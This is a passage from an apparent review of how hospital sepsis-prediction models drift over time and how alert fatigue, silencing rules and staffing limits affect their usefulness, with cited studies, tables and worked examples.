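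Changes in diagnosis coding can do more damage. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in October 2015. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues imitated two commercial sepsis models using the companies' published lists of inputs. One, based on Dascena's model, used six vital signs and age. The other, based on Epic's, used more than 40 kinds of input, including diagnosis codes. They trained recurrent neural networks on Boston intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later years.

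| Inputs | AUROC 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Epic-like inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-like inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

The network had not been trained on ICD-10 codes, so its AUROC fell close to chance once those codes appeared in the data. The codes added almost nothing even when the training data covered all the years: the AUROC was 0.787 with them and 0.783 without. The models are imitations of commercial products and were never updated, so these figures don't measure the products themselves.

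Payment rules also affect how sepsis is coded. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of what happened when the US introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported mortality of these patients fell. Such a change would appear to raise the PPV of a model tested against billing codes, even though no more patients were ill.

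Software updates can change the codes that a model uses to find its inputs. In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) found that the AUROC of a model predicting death, not sepsis, fell by as much as 0.29. When experts grouped the old and new items by clinical meaning, the largest fall was 0.06.

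Changes in clinical practice can shift the labelled onset of sepsis even when the scores stay the same. Yang, Karstens and colleagues found that staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of intensive care in later years, while antibiotic use barely changed. The average onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, probably because the Sepsis-3 onset depends on when staff take cultures. An alert at hour 10 would come an hour after the average onset in the early years and two hours before it in the later years.

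Guo and colleagues measured the combined effect on a fixed threshold. They trained a neural network on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict, four hours after admission, whether sepsis would develop within seven days. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity was 0.65 on patients from the same years but 0.57 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Specificity fell from 0.72 to 0.64 and PPV from 0.22 to 0.16. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, these drops added one missed case and seven false alerts. Sensitivity fell along with specificity, whereas it rose in the second worked example. The model had therefore become worse at ranking patients, and no new threshold could have restored both measures.

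### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The best-documented sudden change in alert rates happened in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from version 1 of the Epic model at four health systems, using a threshold of 6 throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
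|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away and explains part of the rise in the last column, but not all of it. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or 14.4%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients or higher scores. The pattern was clearest at larger hospitals and varied more among smaller ones.

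The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy and are more cautious. More than a quarter of the patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, which means many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and the antibiotics used to treat it don't work against viruses.

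### Slow drift and stability at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts* followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital (M) and a specialist heart and diabetes centre (H). The researchers, most of them at the software company Dedalus, trained a separate model for each condition and hospital on past records and then applied it to later years. The sepsis results were:

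| Hospital and year | Patients with sepsis | Alert rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, 2018 | 1.67% | 11.9% | 0.963 |
| M, 2019 | 1.49% | 13.1% | 0.964 |
| M, 2020 | 1.24% | 14.7% | 0.955 |
| M, 2021 | 1.66% | 17.2% | 0.956 |
| H, 2019 | 3.70% | 12.8% | 0.974 |
| H, 2021 | 3.89% | 12.8% | 0.984 |

The sepsis labels came from discharge codes, and the test used each patient's complete record, which helps explain the high AUROCs. At hospital M, the alert rate rose by almost half while sepsis remained about as common. Even if the model had caught every septic patient, its PPV could not have been above 14% in 2018 or 10% in 2021. Alert rates for delirium and kidney injury rose there too. The researchers think the likely cause is that patient records contained more observations each year. The rise began before the pandemic, and neither hospital had a sudden surge of alerts during it.

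The study concludes that the models remained as useful as before, because a decision-curve analysis found no significant difference between years. That analysis calculates

net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of patients and t is the threshold risk. At t = 2.67%, one true alert is worth about 36 false ones. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients at hospital M therefore cost no more than missing one or two septic patients. This may be a fair valuation of the harm to patients, but it barely registers the extra work for nurses.

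Drift is not inevitable, as Hospital H and the vital-sign model in Boston show. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes another example, a model that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. It ran silently on live data in an Amsterdam emergency department from October 2021 to September 2022. The model had never trained on patients with COVID-19, who made up 10.8% of the 3,035 visits, but its average AUROC of 0.78 was in line with earlier tests. However, one year is a short period, and the model depends mainly on vital signs and routine blood tests.

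### How alerts change their own labels

Once staff act on alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without them. Early antibiotics may stop a patient's organs from failing, so the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and a correct alert counts as false. An alert can also create a sepsis label by prompting a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, so a false alert counts as true.

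The 1,000 patients from the first section show the size of both effects. In one version, alerts prevent sepsis in 30 of the 80 patients correctly flagged. In the other, alerts lead staff to culture and treat 20 of the 135 patients wrongly flagged, and those 20 then receive the sepsis label.

| | No effect on care | 30 cases prevented | 20 patients relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a sepsis label | 80 | 50 | 100 |
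| Sepsis labels without an alert | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 71% | 83% |
| Measured PPV | 37% | 23% | 47% |

The model gives every patient the same score in all three columns. It looks worst when it does the most good.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) extend work published in NEJM AI in 2025. Using a published prediction model, they simulated clinicians treating some of the flagged patients who went untreated in the original data. Some of those treatments prevented the bad outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model was unchanged. They warn that a hospital could respond to such a drop by altering or abandoning a model that works.

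Their correction estimates what would have happened without the alerts. Let E be the change in the share of patients with sepsis that the model causes, which is −0.03 in the second column of results. Then

corrected PPV = measured PPV − E / (share of patients with an alert) = 0.23 + 0.03 / 0.215 = 0.37

corrected sensitivity = 1 − (share with sepsis but no alert) / (measured share with sepsis − E) = 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.80

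Both match the true values. A hospital can't observe E, so it has to estimate it from the treatment:

E = (treatment effect after launch × share treated after) − (treatment effect before × share treated before)

If treatment lowers a patient's risk of sepsis by 30 percentage points and alerts raise the share of patients treated from 20% to 30%, E is −0.09 + 0.06 = −0.03.

In simulations, the corrected values closely followed the true ones. But sepsis is a hard case for the method, which needs a reliable estimate of the benefit of treatment. The international guideline panel rated the evidence on earlier antibiotics as very uncertain. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, while sepsis models may produce hundreds.

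A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and test the model on them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. It could track deaths instead, but deaths also change with the season and with other improvements in care. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the error worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model then gives them higher scores.

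*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a harmful model can also seem accurate. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients die, and the predictions appear correct. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions. If acting on the scores had changed patients' outcomes, the scores would no longer match them. Staff may therefore be ignoring a sepsis model whose calibration stays perfect after launch.

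### Detecting drift

The alert rate is the easiest measure to watch because it needs no sepsis labels. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, separates ordinary variation from a real change. For a series of weekly or monthly values, the usual limits are

mean ± 2.66 × average difference between consecutive values

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of patients at the 24 US hospitals had an alert each day, and the figure typically changed by 0.3 points from one week to the next, which gives control limits of 8.2% and 9.9%. One week after the first case, the figure was 10.6%, so a control chart would have signalled a change at the end of that week, one to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. The number of alerts would have passed its own limit a week later, because patient numbers were falling. A single hospital has fewer patients, so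 its limits would be wider and its warning might come later.

An alert rate doesn't measure whether the alerts are right. Schinkel and colleagues plotted the monthly AUROC, Brier score, rate of positive cultures and patient characteristics on control charts. Only the share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its limits. But with about 250 visits a month, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.70 would have gone undetected.

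For more detail, the hospital can make a calibration plot, which divides patients into equal-sized groups by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share who developed sepsis. If predictions are too high in every group, the whole scale has shifted. If they are too high at the top and too low at the bottom, the model is overconfident. These plots need labels, which arrive late and are affected by the alerts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well a model predicts an earlier substitute outcome, to catch problems sooner. For a sepsis model, the substitute might be a new need for vasopressors within 24 hours, though alerts can affect that too.

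### Repairing a drifted model

Moving the threshold is the quickest repair. In the second worked example, raising it by 0.3 log-odds, from a risk of 10% to 13%, restores exactly the old alerts. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* (2026), on an alert for neurological intensive care, proposes resetting the threshold at regular intervals from recent local cases, but the researchers did not test this in live use. If alerts have increased because more patients are sick, raising the threshold may suppress alerts for patients who need them. To return to a 9% alert rate three weeks into the pandemic, the 24 hospitals would have had to suppress more than half of their alerts.

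Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and can leave the threshold where it is. The usual method, often called Platt scaling, fits two numbers to recent patients:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a moves every score by the same amount, and the slope b spreads the scores out or draws them together. The table shows both corrections with a = −0.3.

| Old risk | Intercept only (b = 1) | Intercept and slope (b = 0.8) |
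|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Schinkel and colleagues would correct the intercept if the model got worse because the outcome became more or less common, and recalibrate more fully if the mix of patients had changed. Suppose sepsis falls from 10% to 5% of patients, as in the first worked example, and the model was well calibrated before. The intercept should then change by about −0.75, which turns an old risk of 10% into 5%. If the threshold stays at 10% after this correction, the model alerts only on patients whose old risk was above 19%. That raises the PPV but misses more cases. The hospital has to choose whether to keep the old sensitivity, PPV or number of alerts, because it can't keep all three.

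Recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients, so it can't repair a model that has become worse at ranking them. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) describes a small model whose Brier score worsened from 0.088 in development to 0.326 on patients from 2024. Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration error, probably because it was fitted to and tested on the same patients, but the Brier score improved only to 0.207.

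Recalibrating on patients whose care the alerts influenced is also risky. In the example with 30 prevented cases, 23% of flagged patients have a sepsis label, compared with 37% without the alerts. A correction fitted to those labels would lower the scores of the patients the alerts were helping, so some of them would no longer trigger an alert.

Retraining can improve how a model ranks patients, but it also changes the sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold. Guo and colleagues retrained their sepsis model on data from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. At the same 10% threshold, sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 0.76 and specificity from 0.64 to 0.68. A model trained only on 2017–2019 patients had a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.74. A hospital that installed either version without checking the threshold would get a different balance of missed cases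 and false alerts. Training methods designed to withstand changes over time did no better than ordinary retraining.

New data may also take a long time to outweigh the old. After the 2008 software change in Boston, Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year on all earlier records. Most still did not recover quickly, and one type began to recover only after about two years of new data.

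Retraining can also teach a model that warning signs are harmless. If an alert led doctors to treat a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate before sepsis developed, the new training data contain those signs with a negative label. In a simulation study of this problem reported by I.M. Matters (2023), models trained on post-deployment data did worse than the original. A new model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model for kidney injury was already in use. When two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers advise developers to simulate their update plan at each hospital before using it, and to record when predictions influence treatment.

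No one knows how often a hospital should make these repairs. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) argues for constant monitoring, because performance worsens as patients and care change. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) reviewed ten studies of models for children in intensive care and found that none tested a model on later years than those it was trained on, reported drift from year to year, or included a plan for recalibration.

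## False alerts and alert fatigue

Even a well-maintained model raises many false alerts when it scores every patient every few minutes. Staff who receive too many may start to ignore all alerts, including the correct ones. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

### How many alerts a unit gets

Suppose a model scores every patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit every 15 minutes, producing 1,920 scores a day. Its specificity is 0.96, close to what Wong and colleagues measured per score for version 2 of the Epic model. Nearly all the scores belong to patients who are not about to develop sepsis, so about 4% of them, or 77 a day, wrongly exceed the alert threshold. If each one triggered an alert, staff would receive a false alert about every 19 minutes.

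Silencing reduces this number. With an eight-hour silence after each alert, a patient can trigger at most three a day, and the unit gets at most 60. The actual number depends on how the 77 scores are spread:

| Spread of the 77 false scores over a day | Alerts without silencing | Alerts with an eight-hour silence |
|---|---|---|
| One patient stays above the threshold for 19 hours | 77 | 3 |
| Four patients stay above it for about five hours each | 77 | 4 |
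| The scores fall at random among all 20 patients | 77 | about 34 |

Real scores are closer to the first two rows, because successive scores use nearly the same data. The model reuses a creatinine result until the next one arrives, and a patient on a ventilator and norepinephrine may need both for days. If the score hovers around the threshold, as unstable scores often do, the same patient can set off a new alert each time the score rises past it. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined.

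Correct alerts are much less common than false ones. If the unit admits five patients a day and one in ten develops sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 60% will correctly flag about two patients a week. The unit would also get 28 false alerts a week if they occurred as in the second row, or about 240 if they occurred at random.

Silencing rules differ between hospitals, which makes alert counts hard to compare. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, a study of a different intensive care alert, avoids this problem by dividing each stay into eight-hour blocks. It counts a block as one alarm if any score in it reaches the threshold. If scores were scattered at random, the invented unit would have 2.2 such alarms per bed per day.

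### Alarms that staff already hear

Sepsis alerts add to frequent alarms from bedside equipment. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in 31 days, in a unit averaging 20 occupied beds. That is nearly 1,000 per bed per day, or about 41 an hour, and staff acted on 5% of them. Ventilators added about 12 more per bed per hour. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports a much lower load in four other units, 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day. Differences in alarm settings and in what each system logs probably explain much of the gap.

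In the noisier unit, 60 sepsis alerts a day would increase the number of monitor alarms by only 0.3%. But a nurse can deal with many monitor alarms at a glance, while a sepsis alert calls for reassessing the patient. If each reassessment takes ten minutes, 34 alerts a day would take nearly six hours of nursing time.

### How staff respond

When clinicians respond to a sepsis alert, they usually dismiss it, often for good reason. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) studied alerts from Epic's model at 14 hospitals of Ochsner Health, a Louisiana-based group, between March and September 2022. The alerts did not run in intensive care or emergency departments. Staff took some action after 8.7% of alerts in March and 12.2% in September. The alert design improved over those months, but more hospitals also joined, so the cause of the rise is uncertain.

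At Ochsner, an alert prompted the nurse to answer three questions about infection, vital signs and organ dysfunction. Nurses answered yes to all three for 237 patients. They started the sepsis protocol for 39 of them (16%). For 182 (77%), they recorded that the patient was already receiving appropriate treatment, so even when staff agreed with the alert, it usually came too late to change care.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments and found that half of the alerts on patients with sepsis came after onset. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that alerts in a children's intensive care unit in Michigan fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after staff had already recognised sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15%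 of the unit's alerts.

Staff can also be slow to acknowledge an alert. In *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, a trial with 23 clinicians, the median time to acknowledge an alert was 169 minutes in the health record and 102 minutes by pager. The trial included only 48 alerts, so the difference could be due to chance. Either delay would use up much of the warning time that most models provide.

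Clinicians often have a low opinion of these alerts. Those interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainee doctors find them disruptive. However, clinicians evaluated most of the alerts from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, so poor response is not inevitable.

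### Evidence that fatigue occurs

Low response rates alone don't demonstrate alert fatigue, because staff may be right to dismiss a false alert. Fatigue means that earlier alerts make staff respond less to later ones, although *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, found no agreed definition and reported that most researchers describe a loss of sensitivity to alarms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, staff have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. In desensitisation, they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. A hospital should reduce the total number of alerts if overload is the cause, but focus on reducing repeats of the same alert if the cause is desensitisation.

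The most direct evidence comes from bedside monitors. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed an alarm as non-actionable if it was false, or if it was correct but needed no intervention or consultation. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions were non-actionable. They then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room:

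| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. But the top group in intensive care included only 27 alarms, and Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Some nurses may have responded slowly because they were busy, rather than because of alarm fatigue. Alarms were also very unevenly distributed, and one child, whom the researchers left out of the analysis, had 1,430 in five hours.

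Slower responses can also reflect sensible triage. In a later study at the same hospital, described in HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond to alarms overall, but about a minute for the 50 critical ones among 11,745. They responded more slowly late in the working day. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at three Swedish hospitals. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than a second in confirming severe alarms and about 21 seconds in confirming milder ones. A sepsis alert probably resembles a mild alarm more than a severe one, because it warns of something that may happen in several hours.

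### Evidence that fatigue harms patients

The evidence of harm consists mostly of incident reports. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The true number may be up to ten times higher. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in such events.

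These reports show that patients have died after alarms failed to bring help. They can't show how often this happens, because they don't count the alarms that staff handled well. They also don't establish that fewer false alarms would have saved the patients. The reports concern medical devices, not sepsis prediction, and the risks differ. A patient may die within minutes if a nurse misses a cardiac arrest alarm, but a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert will usually see the patient again soon, particularly in intensive care.

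The evidence of harm to staff is more direct. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive-care nurses reported alarm-related stress and sleep disturbances. Fatigue from sepsis alerts is therefore likely, but its effect on patients is largely unmeasured.

### How silencing works and what it can hide

A typical silencing rule has four steps:

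1. The model scores the patient every 15 minutes.
2. When a score reaches the threshold and no silence is in force, the system sends an alert and records the time.
3. For the next eight hours the model keeps scoring the patient, but the system sends nothing.
4. When the silence ends, the next score above the threshold triggers a new alert.

Suppose the threshold is 25 and a patient's score reaches 27 at 06:00 because physiotherapy has raised the heart rate. The nurse checks the patient and finds nothing wrong, but the alert mutes any others until 14:00. At 10:00 the patient's blood pressure falls and the score rises to 40. By 12:00 it is 62, and at 13:00 the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The next alert comes at 14:00, an hour after onset. Without the 06:00 alert, the model would have alerted at 10:00, three hours before onset. Muting probably delayed some alerts in the same way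 in the Tufts simulation.

The length of the silence determines how often this can happen. In the invented unit, with false scores scattered at random, the next false score comes on average six hours after a silence ends:

| Length of silence | False alerts a day | Share of the time that a patient has alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 25% |
| 8 hours | 34 | 57% |
| 24 hours | 16 | 80% |

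Silencing alerts for eight hours removes more than half the false ones, but a patient who starts to deteriorate has a 57% chance of doing so while alerts are off. If the false scores cluster in certain patients, most patients' alerts stay on nearly all the time, and the risk of missed deterioration falls mainly on patients with persistently high scores, who are often the sickest. Silencing also does not make the alerts more accurate. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV stayed low.

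### Other ways to limit alerts

Some hospitals silence an alert according to how staff respond to it. At Ochsner, a doctor who answered that the patient did not have sepsis, or was already receiving adequate treatment, turned the alert off for 24 hours. If the patient was receiving comfort care only, it stayed off for the rest of the stay. If the doctor was only reviewing the chart, it turned off for that doctor alone. This approach uses what staff know about the patient, but it depends on their answering. In the Michigan children's unit, the alert kept returning until the nurse completed a form, and incomplete forms caused many of the repeats.

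Another option is to send a new alert during the silence if the score rises further. With a required rise of ten points, the patient in the example above would trigger an alert at 10:00, when the score rose from 27 to 40. This rule suits a model with steady scores, but if scores jump when a single result arrives or disappears, the rule will bring back many of the alerts that the silence was meant to remove.

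Tiered alerts interrupt staff more when a patient's risk is higher. Ochsner put patients in four risk groups and sent interruptive alerts only for the top two. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system with two levels. A warning means staff should watch the patient closely for a few hours, and an alert means they should start treatment. In 88% of patients with sepsis, a correct alert followed a warning. But the false-alarm rate for warnings was relatively high, so staff who treated every warning as urgent would gain little from the second level.

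Hospitals can also send alerts to a remote nurse or a dedicated team, as Duke does with Sepsis Watch. The reviewer reads the chart and contacts the bedside staff only when the alert seems justified. This protects bedside nurses from most false alerts and gives the reviewer practice in recognising true ones, but it concentrates the work. With alerts as frequent as in the random case above and an eight-hour silence, a reviewer covering 200 patients would receive about 114 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which would take 19 hours to review at ten minutes each.

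### Setting the threshold when staff are limited

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out how many patients a hospital should flag when staff can check only some of them. In their model, a patient without an alert still has a chance p₀ of coming up for a check, for instance because a colleague asks for one. An alert raises this chance by Δ. Staff don't check every flagged patient, which Chan and colleagues call noisy compliance. If N is the number of patients and f the share flagged, the expected number of requests for a check is

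requests = N × (p₀ + Δ × f)

Staff can respond to at most M requests to check a patient. If they receive more, they pick which patients to check at random. The hospital aims to check as many patients who need it as possible.

Their main example has 100 patients, p₀ = 0.1, Δ = 0.5 and capacity for 20 checks. The patients' true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. The last column follows from these assumptions:

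| Share flagged | Requests from unflagged patients | Requests from flagged patients | Checks done | Patients checked who need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 12 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 7 | 18 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 6 | 24 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% of patients leaves five checks unused. Flagging 20% uses all 20 checks, but eight go to unflagged patients with a low average risk. At 30%, requests exceed capacity, but the result improves slightly because more checks go to high-risk patients. At 40%, lower-risk flagged patients start to take checks from higher-risk ones, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalisation.

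They prove that, in large systems, the hospital should calculate two shares of patients and flag the larger. The first just fills capacity and equals (M/N − p₀)/Δ, or 20% here. The second maximises the average risk of the patients who request a check and is about 29% here. A threshold chosen only from predicted risk, sensitivity or specificity ignores both staffing and behaviour, so it will be right only by coincidence.

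The gain in this table is small, but it grows when capacity changes. With 40 checks available, the best policy flags 60% of patients and reaches 26 who need care, while a hospital that keeps flagging 40% reaches 21. With only ten checks, a hospital that matched alerts to capacity would send none, because requests without alerts already fill the ten places. It would reach five patients who need care, compared with about seven if it flagged 30%.

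Chan and colleagues then applied the method to 85,160 past encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering using scores from version 2 of the Epic model to add patients to a watch list, and a physician assistant would check those patients. In each simulated shift, the assistant covered 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them. The outcome was the number of checked patients who developed sepsis within eight hours, by the CDC's surveillance definition.

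Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. Flagging 20% produces about 40 requests, so it works well when the assistant can do 40 checks and less well when the assistant can do more or fewer. When time was very short, the best policy was to flag only the top 8%, or 16 patients.

The simulation also compared the Epic model (AUROC 0.826) with a tree-based model trained by Chan and colleagues (AUROC 0.806). When the assistant could do only 10 to 30 checks, the tree-based model found on average 13% more patients with sepsis, and up to 23% more, despite its lower AUROC. It was better at identifying cases among the few highest scores, which matter most when staff are scarce. The AUROC gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that a hospital with so few staff would never use.

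These results show how much staffing could matter, but they are not evidence from live use. Chan and colleagues did not measure how often staff check patients. They consulted a clinical collaborator and estimated that staff would check 10% of patients without an alert and 60% with one. The main simulation also assumes that the assistant picks requests at random, although the proposed threshold still did nearly as well as the best one when the assistant took the highest scores first, except at very low capacity. The most important omission is fatigue. The model keeps the 60% rate fixed however many alerts the hospital sends, but the children's hospital data suggest that responses worsen as uninformative alarms accumulate. If that also holds for sepsis alerts, then when capacity is plentiful, the best number of alerts is probably lower than the model calculates.

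### When a low PPV is acceptable

Many doctors would argue that a low PPV is acceptable if the alerts catch sepsis. If a false alert takes a few minutes and a missed case can be fatal, a hospital should accept many false alerts for each true one. If the benefit of one true alert equals the harm of W false ones, an alert is worthwhile whenever the patient's risk of sepsis exceeds 1/(1 + W), which is 4.8% when W = 20.

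The net-benefit formula from the German study of drift can test this. Per 1,000 patients, it becomes

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts / W

Applied to the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with each patient counted once and the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, it gives these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
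| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| True alerts | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Net benefit at W = 20 | 16 | 33 | 18 | 9 |
| Net benefit at W = 5 | −8 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| W at which alerts break even | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| W above which checking everyone is better | 49 | 32 | 65 | 131 |

The objection holds up well here. If a true alert is worth 20 false ones (W = 20), the alerts are worthwhile at all four systems, even at Michigan, where the PPV is only 13%. But if missed cases are so harmful, and checks take so little effort, that W is 40, Oregon would do better to check every patient than to rely on the model at this threshold. The limits in the last row are based on the optimistic assumption that a single check would find every case, so the real limits are higher.

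The calculation also depends on staff doing one check per patient. If they had to respond to every score above the threshold, they would face 20 to 34 false alerts for each true one over a 12-hour horizon. At W = 20, the net benefit would then be zero at MetroHealth and negative at the other three. Silencing and watch lists bring the workload closer to one check per patient, so the case for accepting a low PPV depends on them.

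Many true alerts help less than the formula assumes. At Ochsner, 77% of the patients whom nurses judged likely to have sepsis were already receiving treatment. If the same share of true alerts at the four systems came too late to help, the break-even W would rise about fourfold, to between 12 and 29. The Ochsner figures come from wards. In intensive care, a check takes less time because a nurse is usually near the bed, but an alert is also more likely to repeat what the nurse already knows.

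Fatigue makes each false alert more harmful as the number grows, but the formula gives them all the same weight. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold so that the model catches 80% of sepsis cases instead of 60%, and the extra false alerts reduce the share of alerts that staff act on from 80% to 50%. Staff would then act on alerts for 40% of patients with sepsis, down from 48%. A hospital can detect this only if it records how staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the alerts are.

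## Whether live sepsis alerts improve care and survival

An accurate alert can still leave patients no better off. It has to reach staff before they have started treatment, they have to believe it and act on it, and treatment has to work better because it came sooner. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 150 would die without an alert:

- The model flags 800 of them.
- Staff have not yet started treating 240 of the 800.
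- They act promptly on the alert for 144 of those 240.
- Earlier treatment lowers the risk of death in those 144 patients from 15% to 12%.

The alerts then prevent about four deaths, or 3% of the total. A better model that flagged 950 patients would prevent about five. Getting staff to act on every timely alert from the original model would prevent about seven. The numbers are invented, but 240 of 800 is fairly close to the share of likely sepsis cases at Ochsner Health that staff were not yet treating.

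The best-known studies of live alerts report far larger benefits, with 14% to 19% fewer deaths. The TREWS study compares patients whose alerts got a prompt response with those whose alerts did not, and the COMPOSER study compares the periods before and after launch. A smaller number of trials randomise patients, shifts, wards or whole departments.

### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, has the best published record of getting staff to respond. Its alert opens a page in the patient's record where a clinician confirms or rejects sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, and the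 system's sensitivity was 82%. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

The commentary credits much of the difference to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in other ways. As a direct result of clinicians' feedback, TREWS alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, which probably makes its alerts more believable but also later.

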